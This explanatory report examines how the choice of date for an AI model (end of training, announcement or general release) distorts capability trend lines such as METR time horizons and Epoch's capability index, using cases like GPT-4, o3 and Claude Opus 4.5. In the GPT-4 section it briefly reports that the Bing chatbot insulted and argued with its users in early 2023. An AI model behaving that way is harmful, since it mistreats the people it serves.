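# Dating AI models on capability trends by announcement, release or end of training

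## How capability trends are drawn, and what a wrong date does to them

A capability trend is a line that researchers fit to AI models' test scores over time. Each model is a point on a chart, with its score on the vertical axis and a date on the horizontal axis. That date is almost always the model's general release date, the day the public could first use it. When people talk about the pace of AI progress, they usually mean the slope of this line. Forecasters extend the line to guess when models will be able to do some kind of work, and when a new model scores well above the line, they ask whether progress has sped up.

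Critics of these charts mostly question the vertical axis, asking whether the tests are fair and whether they measure anything useful. The horizontal axis also involves a choice, because a model has no single obvious date. A developer finishes training a model, lets its own staff use it, perhaps announces it or lends it to outside testers, and then releases it. Months can pass between the end of training and the release, and some models are never generally released.

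### Two measures of ability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, produces the better-known chart. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them. The tasks range from a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, to eight hours or more, such as speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips. They then ran each AI model on the same tasks and fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating its chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

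A horizon of two hours therefore describes task difficulty. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it has an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at roughly a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

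Kwa and colleagues plotted each horizon against the model's release date and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tracker page uses the same axis and covers what METR calls "public frontier language models". METR tests some models before release but publishes their horizons only once the models are public.

The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Two models appear to fix the scale, since Epoch lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no error range for either. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126.19, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.48. Epoch also plots models by release date.

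Time horizons grow exponentially, so analysts plot them on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. The ECI rises by roughly the same number of points each year, so it makes a straight line on a linear scale.

### The frontier, the breakpoint and the slope ratio

Both organisations' trends give some models more weight than others. Epoch's table holds well over a hundred models, but its trend line since September 2024 is based on 13 of them. These are the frontier models, which Epoch picks by going through the list in date order and keeping each model that beats all the earlier ones. Statisticians call this a running maximum.

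Dates therefore affect both where models sit on the time axis and which models count as records. GPT-5.5 Pro entered the frontier on 23 April 2026 with a score of 161.71, and Claude Fable 5 passed it on 9 June. If Fable 5 were dated seven weeks earlier, GPT-5.5 Pro would no longer be a record and would drop out of the fit. Epoch's table contains a similarly doubtful date, listing a model labelled "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" as released on 25 January 2024. That date doesn't affect the fit, but only because the model scored 125.98, a fifth of a point below GPT-4's record.

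To test whether progress has changed speed, an analyst can use a two-piece fit, which has one slope up to some date, the breakpoint, and another slope after it. The analyst can choose the breakpoint in advance or estimate it from the data. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, and a ratio of 1 means no change. Epoch's current chart uses a related method, with separate lines for two families of model. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models, a ratio of a little over 2. The reasoning line also starts almost five points above where the other line stood on the same day, so the chart shows a jump as well as a steeper slope.

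A regime change means a lasting change of slope. A single outstanding model can instead produce a step, after which the old pace resumes, and the two cases look the same on the day that model appears. An early-2026 LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, claimed that the slope had changed, with horizons growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. On the logarithmic scale, that is a slope ratio of about 2.1. The post also predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, so it describes a fast phase more than a permanent change.

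The claim that drew most attention came in November 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, built mostly from the company's own internal tests. According to the blogger thezvi, who quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called it the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm. Outsiders cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Thezvi concedes that one can argue from public models alone for a single step at Anthropic's Claude Mythos,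 whose Preview version the company first held back, and no other change of pace.

### Where the trends stand

| Measure | Period | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon (METR, January 2026) | since 2019 | doubles every 196.5 days |
| 50% time horizon (METR, January 2026) | since 2023 | doubles every 130.8 days |
| 50% time horizon (METR, January 2026) | since 2024 | doubles every 88.6 days |
| ECI, non-reasoning models (Epoch AI) | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 points a year |
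| ECI, reasoning models (Epoch AI, data of September 2026) | since September 2024 | 14 points a year |

The METR figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. For the period since 2023, the old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new one gives 131. The two fits use mostly the same models, so the change of tasks accounts for some of the difference. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then reported a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which would flatten the recent trend somewhat.

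*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's new plot includes far longer tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, with weaker results on work that calls for judgment. It gives the older plot's doubling time as four months. That fits METR's figure of 131 days (4.3 months) for the years since 2023 and is a reasonable round number for the current pace.

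The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The gap between this and Epoch's 14 may reflect the choice of window rather than a small acceleration. In Epoch's public table, the frontier rose at 16.5 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, but the rate falls to 14.9 if the window runs seven weeks longer, to Claude Fable 5. Two-point slopes are crude, but they show that a few weeks at the end of a short window can change the rate by about a tenth.

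### Exchanging months for ability

Suppose the trend is a straight line, *a* + *b*·*t*, where *t* is the date and *b* the slope, and a model sits exactly on it at its true date. If the model is plotted too early by *d*, its score stays the same but the line is lower by *b*·*d*, so the model appears *b*·*d* above the trend. On the chart, it looks the same as a correctly dated model that scored *b*·*d* better than expected. If the model is plotted too late by *d*, it appears *b*·*d* below the line.

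Time horizons follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a dating error of *d* months puts an on-trend model off the line by a factor of 2^(*d*/doubling time in months). If the doubling time is four months, an on-trend model dated four months too early appears to have twice the time horizon the trend predicts. The ECI rises by about 15 points a year, so each month of error shifts a model by about 1.25 points relative to the trend.

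| Date too early by | Horizon looks too long by a factor of (7-month doubling) | Horizon looks too long by a factor of (4-month doubling) | ECI looks too high by (15 points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.25 points |
| 2 months | 1.22 | 1.41 | 2.5 points |
| 4 months | 1.49 | 2.00 | 5 points |
| 6 months | 1.81 | 2.83 | 7.5 points |

The same dating error matters more when progress is faster. At the pace Kwa and colleagues measured, a one-month error in a model's date is equivalent to an error of about 10% in its horizon. The equivalent error is 19% at a four-month doubling time and about 27% at METR's rate since 2024.

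An error in a measured time horizon can also be converted into months, which helps in judging how much a dating error matters beside the ordinary errors of testing. At a four-month doubling time, METR's 20% correction equals about 1.3 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human completion times behind the chart. A systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or almost five months. For any one model, then, a dating error of a few weeks is small beside the possible testing error. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, presumably because errors in the human times push most models the same way and barely change the slope. A dating error that grew or shrank over the years, however, would change the slope.

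Converting time horizons into months of lead assumes that each doubling is an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives good reason to doubt this. Fithian used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs to re-estimate how difficulty for AI varies with the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rises. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A lead in months at the short end of the scale probably reflects a smaller difference in ability than it seems to.

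### The time lead

A model's distance from the trend is often clearer in months than in points or multiples. This time lead is the model's height above the line divided by the line's slope, and it measures how much longer the trend would have taken to reach that score.

GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored 161.71 on the ECI on a day when Epoch's trend stood at 160.13, which put it 1.58 points above the line. The line climbs about 1.18 points a month, so the model was 1.3 months ahead. Epoch's 90% interval for the model's score runs from 158.95 to 164.88, so the model could be anywhere from one month behind the trend to four months ahead. Epoch's fit includes GPT-5.5 Pro, which raises the line a little and so makes the lead look slightly too small.

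The same calculation puts all 13 frontier models on that line between 1.8 months behind the trend (GPT-5 Pro) and 1.4 months ahead of it (o1). A two-month dating error would be larger than any of these gaps.

How far a model is ahead of the trend depends on the assumed doubling time as well as on the model's horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how quickly one of her forecasts came to look too cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12, an increase of 1.26 doublings. On a trend drawn through Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 is 6.3 months ahead at the old seven-month doubling time, 2.6 months ahead at four months, and 1.2 months ahead at METR's rate since 2024. Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally, and across the 95% interval (5.3 to 66 hours) the four-month estimate ranges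 from about two months behind the trend to a year ahead.

When a model appears above the line like this, progress may be faster or the model's date may be wrong, and a second test does not necessarily show which. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 was also about 1.8 months ahead of where Epoch's slope would have put it, starting from Opus 4.5. But a wrong date shifts a model's lead by the same number of months on every measure, so a dating effect would also make the two tests agree. Both models are plotted by release date. If Anthropic had taken about two months less to get from the end of training to release with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, most of the lead on both charts would come from that shorter delay rather than from faster progress.

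## The dates a model can carry, and which question each one answers

To find out whether a shorter delay explains Opus 4.6's lead, an analyst would need to know the day Anthropic finished training it, but developers seldom publish that date. A model can have as many as eight dates between its training run and its appearance on a chart, so two careful people can correctly plot the same model months apart.

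### Eight dates

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large amount of writing. In post-training, the developer adjusts the resulting weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) using example answers, human ratings and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Dates not tied to training depend on who can use the model and who hears about it.

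| Date | What happens that day | Who knows it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | The developer finishes the long text-prediction run | The developer, unless it discloses the date | The developer had the computing power and data for such a model |
| End of post-training | The developer finishes the weights that it will release or lend out for testing | The developer | The measured ability existed |
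| Internal-use date | The developer's own staff can first use the model | The staff | The model could start to speed up the developer's own work |
| Outside evaluation | An independent tester first runs the model | The developer and the tester, until the tester reports | Somebody outside the company has seen the ability |
| Announcement date | The developer first publishes the model's existence or results | Everyone | The developer claims the ability, though the system may still change |
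| Limited access | Selected customers, partners or subscribers can first use the model | Those users, and usually everyone | The model works outside the company |
| General release date | The public can first use the model | Everyone | Anybody can put the ability to use |
| Database date | A compiler enters a date in a table | Everyone, though few know the compiler's rule | The compiler's choice among the other dates |

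"End of training" without a qualifier means the day the developer finished the weights that were later tested or released to the public. This is normally the end of post-training. For older models, developers have often disclosed only the earlier date when pretraining ended.

The rows follow the usual order, but there are many exceptions. Limited access to GPT-4 came before its announcement, because Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group in February 2023 and didn't disclose that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 until OpenAI released the model five weeks later. Testers also sometimes work with weights that the public never gets. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (an intermediate saved version of the weights) a week before OpenAI released the model.

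An outside evaluation has two dates, because testers publish later than they test. The list of reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* shows that the time between a model's release and METR's report on it varies. METR published its report on o1-preview the day OpenAI released the model, its report on GPT-4o 86 days after release, and its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 132 days after release.

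### Matching the date to the question

People mostly use capability charts to ask what developers can build, what the public can use, or what an observer had reason to believe at some point. Write *S* for a model's score, *E* for the day its developer finished training it, *R* for the day of general release and *P* for the day somebody published the score. On any day *t*:

- the build frontier is the highest *S* among models with *E* ≤ *t*;
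- the use frontier is the highest *S* among models with *R* ≤ *t*;
- the known frontier is the highest *S* among models with *P* ≤ *t*.

Developers finish a model before they release it, so the build frontier is never below the use frontier. The known frontier can lag behind both when testers are slow. It can also be ahead of the use frontier when a developer publishes results for an unreleased model.

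November 2025 is a good example. *AI Doubling Rate*, a page on a course website, reproduces METR's horizons of 2.3 hours for GPT-5, 2.9 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI released Codex-Max on 19 November, and METR published its horizon the same day. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, but METR added it only on 19 December, according to its tracker's update log. On 1 December, the public could therefore use a model with a 4.8-hour horizon, but the longest horizon on METR's chart was 2.9 hours. On 15 November, the longest horizon available to the public was 2.3 hours, while Anthropic very probably already had a model with a 4.8-hour horizon.

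The general release date is exactly right for tracking what the public can use, but it is too late by the whole release lag for tracking what developers can build. If the lag grows or shrinks over time, the slope of the trend is distorted too. Release dates are mostly the right choice for estimating when AI will affect a line of paid work, because customers can't buy an unreleased model. Finding out whether AI has begun to speed up AI research requires the end of training or the internal-use date, since any speed-up can begin as soon as staff have the model. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic concerns this second kind of question, so release dates are a poor fit for it.

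The publication date is the right one for judging whether a forecaster should have known better, or whether alarm was reasonable at the time. It is a poor axis for charting progress. METR added Gemini 3 Pro to its tracker 77 days after Google released it and six weeks after adding Opus 4.5, the newer model. A chart by publication date would put the two in the wrong order because of METR's workload.

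Re-dating models requires no new testing. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical framework for METR's data uses release dates to plot horizons, not to estimate them. An analyst can therefore keep every horizon as it is, change the dates and fit the line again.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the stand-ins

Kwa and colleagues define a model's release date as the date the lab first publicly announced it, which is an announcement date. METR does not apply this definition consistently.

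OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published results for the full-size model, but it released the weights of only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full-size model in November. The copy of METR's data in *AI Doubling Rate* uses the February date. Dating the model by general release would move it to November, almost nine months later. The February date is better for tracking what developers could build, and the November date is better for tracking what the public could use.

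GPT-2 is the first point on METR's chart, so the nine months between its February and November dates have some effect on the slope. The horizon went from 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 to 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, or 12.8 doublings. A line through those two points gives a doubling time of 193 days with the February date and 173 days with the November date. METR's full fit would move less because it also depends on the models in between. Two charts could therefore show different trends even if they used the same horizon for every model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for instance, takes its horizons directly from METR's analysis, so only the dates could make the two organisations' charts differ.

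METR dates GPT-3 to 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI published the paper on it. OpenAI kept a waiting list for its programming interface (API) until November 2021, so on the strictest reading of "general release" GPT-3 would be dated almost 18 months later. METR dates o1 to 5 December 2024, when ChatGPT subscribers got it, although OpenAI had published the first o1 results on 12 September, when it released the weaker o1-preview. The early models are therefore dated by announcement and some later ones by release. This slightly lengthens the time between them, so long-run progress looks slightly slower than it would if every model were dated by release.

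METR never tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because OpenAI had already withdrawn both from its API. Kwa and colleagues explain in a footnote that they instead ran the closest models still available, davinci-002 for GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI advertised as performing equally well. They plotted the results at the original models' dates. The point for GPT-3.5 is therefore at 15 March 2022, although MEO Advisors' *OpenAI*, a model listing that draws on the marketplace OpenRouter, gives 28 September 2023 as the release date of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

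The original model's date is the right one for showing what developers could build. If the stand-in for GPT-3.5 really is equivalent, OpenAI had a model with a 36-second horizon in March 2022. At the stand-in's own date, GPT-3.5 would no longer set a record, because GPT-4, with a horizon of over five minutes, was already six months old. The GPT-3 stand-in would drop out of the frontier for the same reason, leaving GPT-2 as the only frontier model before GPT-4.

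METR's choice relies on OpenAI's statement that the old and new models perform similarly. If the GPT-3.5 stand-in had twice the time horizon of the original, its point would be one doubling too high. On a trend that doubles every seven months, that has the same effect as dating the model seven months too early. METR (2026) did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 for Time Horizon 1.1, so the long-run trend still includes the old stand-in values.

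### GPT-4's missing months

OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-4, the safety document that accompanied the model, that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022". It released the model on 14 March 2023. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launch, which matches these dates if August and March both count as whole months.

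By the end of August 2022 OpenAI had weights that it regarded as finished in some sense, but according to the same passage of the system card, it kept improving the model afterwards, so the public probably did not receive the August weights. Most of the commenters who discussed the passage in 2023 took "finished training" to mean the end of pretraining, with fine-tuning still to come. One called the wording needlessly ambiguous, since fine-tuning is training too.

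Another commenter tried to narrow down when post-training had produced a releasable GPT-4. The Bing chatbot insulted and argued with its users in February 2023, which the commenter took as a clue that no such version existed in 2022. This is reasonable evidence about the model's manners but much weaker evidence about the abilities that capability trends measure, since a rude model can still write good code.

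GPT-4 therefore has a likely date for the end of pretraining (August 2022) and a seven-month window for the end of training. Epoch AI and METR both use 14 March 2023. At the six points a year that Epoch measured for non-reasoning models, seven months of progress is about 3.5 points. This is small compared with Epoch's interval for GPT-4's score, which is more than nine points wide. Changing GPT-4's date can still affect a fitted trend, because GPT-4 is the first record-setting model in Epoch's series and the models at the ends of a line have the most influence on its slope.

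GPT-4 also shows how much a release date depends on a company's decisions. OpenAI recruited forecasters to estimate how the launch would affect competition between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce what OpenAI called acceleration risk, meaning racing that erodes safety standards and shortens timelines. OpenAI released the model in March 2023. If it had waited, charts by release date would show GPT-4 in September 2023 with the same score, and progress up to then would look slower even though OpenAI's ability to build models would have been the same.

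### Two systems with the name o3

OpenAI previewed o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, on 20 December 2024 and released a model with that name on 16 April 2025. The preview came with striking test results, but December may not be the model's true date, and the 117 days before the release may not be simply release lag.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, tested both the December system and the April one and reported that OpenAI had confirmed they were different models. The December system had trained on part of the public ARC-AGI puzzles, while the April model had not, and every version that OpenAI released used less computing power than the one ARC Prize had tested in December. Accordingly, the April model scored lower on the first version of the test. It solved 41% of the puzzles at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting, while the December system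 solved 75.7% at its lower computing budget and 87.5% at its higher one.

A date and a score have to come from the same system, so the December date goes with the December scores. METR measured its 1.6-hour horizon on the April model, so that horizon cannot be dated to December, even though the two systems share a name. METR has no horizon for the December system. OpenAI finished the April weights before 16 April but has not disclosed the day.

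In spring 2025, a commenter on METR's chart showed what happens when an analyst combines the two. The commenter dated o3's horizon to the December preview and compared it with o1's, which gave growth of 5.7 times every seven months, while METR's trend was a doubling. At that pace, a public model should have had a horizon of about 4.6 hours by early May, but none did. The commenter concluded that a trend so sensitive to when companies show their models is not worth much.

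The calculation had a second mismatch, because it dated o1's 40-minute horizon to September, when OpenAI had released only o1-preview, which had a 22-minute horizon. If each model's horizon is placed at its own release date (5 December for o1, 16 April for o3), the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.9 every seven months. That is still fast, and the estimate is still based on two data points.

The choice of date matters more for o3 than for most models because o3 lay above Kwa and colleagues' long-run trend even at its April date (p = 0.006). At their doubling time of 207 days, moving it back to December would have raised its horizon relative to the trend by a further factor of about 1.5.

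### Database dates and snapshot labels

Most analysts take their dates from a database. Epoch AI published a version of its index with data up to December 2025. Its later table covers models into the summer of 2026, and some of the dates changed between the two.

| Model | Date in Epoch's earlier table | Date in Epoch's later table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | 9 April 2025 | 31 March 2025 | 9 days |
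| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 17 June 2025 | 5 June 2025 | 12 days |
| Grok-3 mini | 9 April 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 76 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 13 December 2023 | 64 days |
| Falcon-40B | 15 March 2023 | 25 May 2023 | 71 days |
| Yi-34B | 22 November 2023 | 2 November 2023 | 20 days |

The last row looks like a mistake, because the date for Yi 6B, the smaller version of Yi-34B, changed the opposite way, from 2 to 22 November. The Gemini rows come from staged launches. Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and widened access over the following weeks, so 25 March, 31 March and 9 April could each mark a real step. For the June version, Google put out a preview on 5 June and declared the model generally available on 17 June.

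These discrepancies don't change Epoch's frontier. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 and came before o3 whichever of its three dates is used, and the models with larger discrepancies were far from setting a record. The 15-day spread also has little effect on the trend, since at 14 points a year it amounts to about 0.6 points.

The name "Gemini 2.5 Pro" causes more confusion than the dates do. It covers versions from March, May and June 2025, which score 144.63, 143.04 and 145.84 on Epoch's index. METR's entry is dated 5 June, so it refers to a different version from the one on Epoch's frontier.

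METR's data also help explain the doubtful GPT-4 Turbo entry in Epoch's table. *AI Doubling Rate* lists two versions, one from 6 November 2023 and one from 25 January 2024. Epoch's entry seems to combine the name of the first with the date of the second.

Some release dates in the table cannot be actual release dates. Epoch's earlier table marks Llama 2-34B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 15B as unreleased, but the later table gives each a "release date", presumably the day the developer published results for it. The earlier table also has dates for Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher, which are all unreleased.

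Outsiders can bypass the compilers by reading the date off the model's identifier, the technical name that programmers use to call a particular version. Developers often put a date in this name, and if it marks when they froze the weights, as it seems to, it gives the end of training. The identifier for Claude Opus 4.5 ends in 20251101, or 1 November 2025, which is 23 days before Anthropic released the model.

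Other labels don't follow that rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's label is 20 June 2024, the day Anthropic released it, and a company is unlikely to finish, test and launch a model in one day. OpenAI's label for o1 is 17 December 2024, when the model reached the API, though ChatGPT subscribers had been using it since 5 December. Epoch AI uses the label dates for o1 and for Claude 3 Opus, which is labelled 29 February 2024. METR dates Claude 3 Opus to 4 March, the day Anthropic announced it. For Opus 4.5, Epoch uses the release date, so one column of its table mixes label dates and release dates.

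The choice of date can change which models count as frontier models. If METR plotted Opus 4.5 at 1 November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released on 19 November and has a shorter horizon, would no longer set a record and would drop out of any fit to frontier models. The choice also affects how far ahead of a trend a model appears. On Epoch's trend line, o1 is furthest ahead, by 1.4 months. With METR's date for o1, which is 12 days earlier, the lead would be about 1.8 months.

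### Whether training ever ends

A more basic objection is that training has no single end date. Developers save many checkpoints during pretraining, train several variants of a model in post-training, and keep changing it after release. Epoch lists three versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, with slowly rising scores (128.80, 129.05 and 129.36).

The objection holds for dating a product name but is much weaker for dating a score, because a tester runs one particular set of weights, which the developer finished on a particular day. For example, the GPT-4.5 checkpoint that METR received existed at least a week before the public release. OpenAI may well have kept adjusting the model during that last week, but METR's results apply to the version it had. Anyone plotting those results against the build frontier should use the checkpoint's date, even if only OpenAI knows it exactly.

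If a model gains most of its ability in pretraining and the last months of work mainly improve its behavior, the date of the final weights is too late for the ability being measured. GPT-4 may be such a case. For recent reasoning models, whose developers add a good deal of ability through reinforcement learning, the end of pretraining would be much too early. The more accurate of the two dates has probably changed over the years, and a chart that used the end of pretraining throughout would date the newest abilities too early.

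The other difficulty is that testers measure more than the weights. METR combines each model with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. A 2023 model with a 2025 scaffold may do things that nobody could have got out of it in 2023. The date of the weights is still the right date for what the model could do in principle, but it is somewhat early for what developers could actually get from the model at the time.

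In practice, analysts have to estimate the end of training as a range. The latest possible date is the first day anyone outside the company used the same weights, and the earliest is the end of pretraining, if the developer has disclosed it. For the released version of GPT-4, the range is about seven months wide. Claude Opus 4.5's label suggests that training ended 23 days before release, if Anthropic's labels mean what they appear to mean.

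## Release lags that stay constant, shrink or grow

Anthropic probably released Claude Opus 4.5 about 23 days after training ended. A single release lag (the time from the end of training to general release) has almost no effect on the measured pace of progress. When models are dated by release, the slope of a trend depends on whether the lag changes from one model to the next. A constant lag of seven months produces the same slope as a constant lag of a week. If a developer cut its lag from seven months to a week, its progress would appear to speed up even if its models were improving at the same rate as before.

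### How a changing lag changes the slope

Suppose ability grows linearly with the date training ends, so a model that finishes training on day *E* scores *a* + *b*·*E*. Its developer releases it on day *R* = *E* + *L*, where *L* is the release lag.

If a developer finishes training two models 12 months apart and releases each one three months later, the releases are also 12 months apart and a chart by release date shows the true slope. If it instead releases the first after five months and the second after two, the releases are only nine months apart. The chart then shows 12 months of progress over nine months, so the slope looks a third steeper than it is.

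For the general rule, write *L*′ for the number of months by which the lag changes when training dates advance by one month. It is negative when the lag is shrinking. While training dates advance by one month, ability rises by *b* and release dates advance by 1 + *L*′ months. The slope by release date is therefore

*b* / (1 + *L*′).

| What happens to the lag | *L*′ | Slope by release date | A true 4-month doubling time looks like |
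|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0 | *b* | 4.0 months |
| It falls from 7 months to 1 over 36 months of training dates | −1/6 | 1.20 *b* | 3.3 months |
| It grows from 1 month to 7 over 36 months of training dates | +1/6 | 0.86 *b* | 4.7 months |
| It grows from 1 month to 7 over 12 months of training dates | +1/2 | 0.67 *b* | 6.0 months |
| It drops once, from 5 months to 1 | 0 before and after the drop | *b*, with a jump of 4 months' progress | 4.0 months, with one sudden doubling |

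If models are released a constant *L* months after training ends, dating them by release moves the trend line *L* months later without changing its slope. Forecasts from that line predict when the public will get an ability, which the developer will have had *L* months earlier.

A growing lag can hide a real acceleration. If developers' true pace rose by half while the lag grew by half a month per month, the two effects would cancel exactly (1.5*b* / 1.5 = *b*), and the chart would show no change.

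A one-time cut in the lag produces a jump, after which the trend continues on a parallel line. The formula fails at the moment of the cut, because the lag falls by more than a month per month and the order of releases reverses. If a developer cuts its lag from five months to one but still holds a model finished just before the change for the full five months, that model comes out after models finished up to four months later. The older model would never set a record and would drop out of a fit to frontier models.

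A different kind of jump can occur because several developers share the frontier. Suppose two companies build equally good models at the same time, but one releases them after one month and the other after four. On a chart by release date, the first company is three months ahead and holds every record. If that company is a newcomer, the frontier jumps by three months of progress when it arrives, although neither company has changed its release lag or its rate of progress.

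### The most that a shrinking lag can explain

A lag cannot fall below zero, which limits how much false acceleration it can create. Suppose a chart covers *W* months of release dates, and the lag shrinks by *D* months in that time. Training dates then advance by *W* + *D* months, and ability rises by *b*·(*W* + *D*). The chart spreads that rise over only *W* months, so progress looks *k* = (*W* + *D*) / *W* times as fast as it really is. Solving for *D* gives the limit:

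*D* = (*k* − 1) × *W*.

A shrinking lag can make progress look twice as fast for a year only if it starts at 12 months or longer, because it has to shrink by 12 months over that year.

| Progress looks faster by | Lag must shrink over 6 months by | Over 12 months by | Over 24 months by | Longest possible duration if the lag starts at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 4.8 months | 35 months |
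| 50% | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 7 months |

The limit is exact for a rate that runs from the first model in the window to the last. Most analysts fit a least-squares line instead, and a cut in the lag can distort its slope somewhat more. In the worst case for evenly spaced releases, the whole cut comes in the middle of the window, and the extra slope is one and a half times what the end-to-end calculation gives. A cut of eight months, instead of 12, would then make the pace appear to double over a year.

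The false acceleration caused by a shrinking lag also has to end, because the lag can't shrink forever. When it stops shrinking, the slope returns to its true value, which looks like a slowdown. A growing lag has no such limit, since a company can keep a model private for as long as it likes, so charts by release date can hide a real acceleration for much longer than they can show a false one.

### How long the lags have been

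Developers seldom disclose when they finish training, so the evidence on lags consists of a few disclosures and indirect clues. In an analysis of how long AI chips stay in use at the frontier, Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement.

GPT-4's release lag was at most about seven months, if its pretraining ended in August 2022. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, from November 2023, by which time something known as Q* existed, to the first o1 release in September 2024. o1's release lag was probably shorter, because OpenAI could have trained the weights it released long after it had the idea for the method.

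Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before, which is the best early clue to its release lag. The lag was roughly two to five months if he meant the version released in June 2024, or six to nine if he meant the improved version from October 2024. He may have meant only pretraining, in which case the lag was shorter for either version.

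Buck thinks that companies now release models fairly soon after they finish training and evaluating them. He attributes this to competition and doubts that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. He also estimates that working inside an AI company gives people about 2.5 months of foresight. That figure covers all private information, including safety methods, so it isn't an estimate of the release lag.

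The date when outside testers first got access to a model shows that some version of it existed by then, without relying on what the developer says about training. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these dates from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the original documents. The entries below are therefore provisional, though most include a quotation from the source.

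| Model | General release | First known outside access | Minimum age of some version at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Not disclosed (OpenAI began recruiting testers in August 2022) | Unknown, possibly about 7 months |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Early March 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 3 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 28 days |
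| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 4 November 2025 | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 13 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 24 January 2026 | 12 days |

The seven-month figure for GPT-4 is the least reliable here. OpenAI wrote that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, but they may not have had the model until later. The ten-week figure for GPT-4o is also uncertain because its testers worked with snapshots from different stages of training, and the weights that OpenAI released in May were almost certainly newer than the first snapshot.

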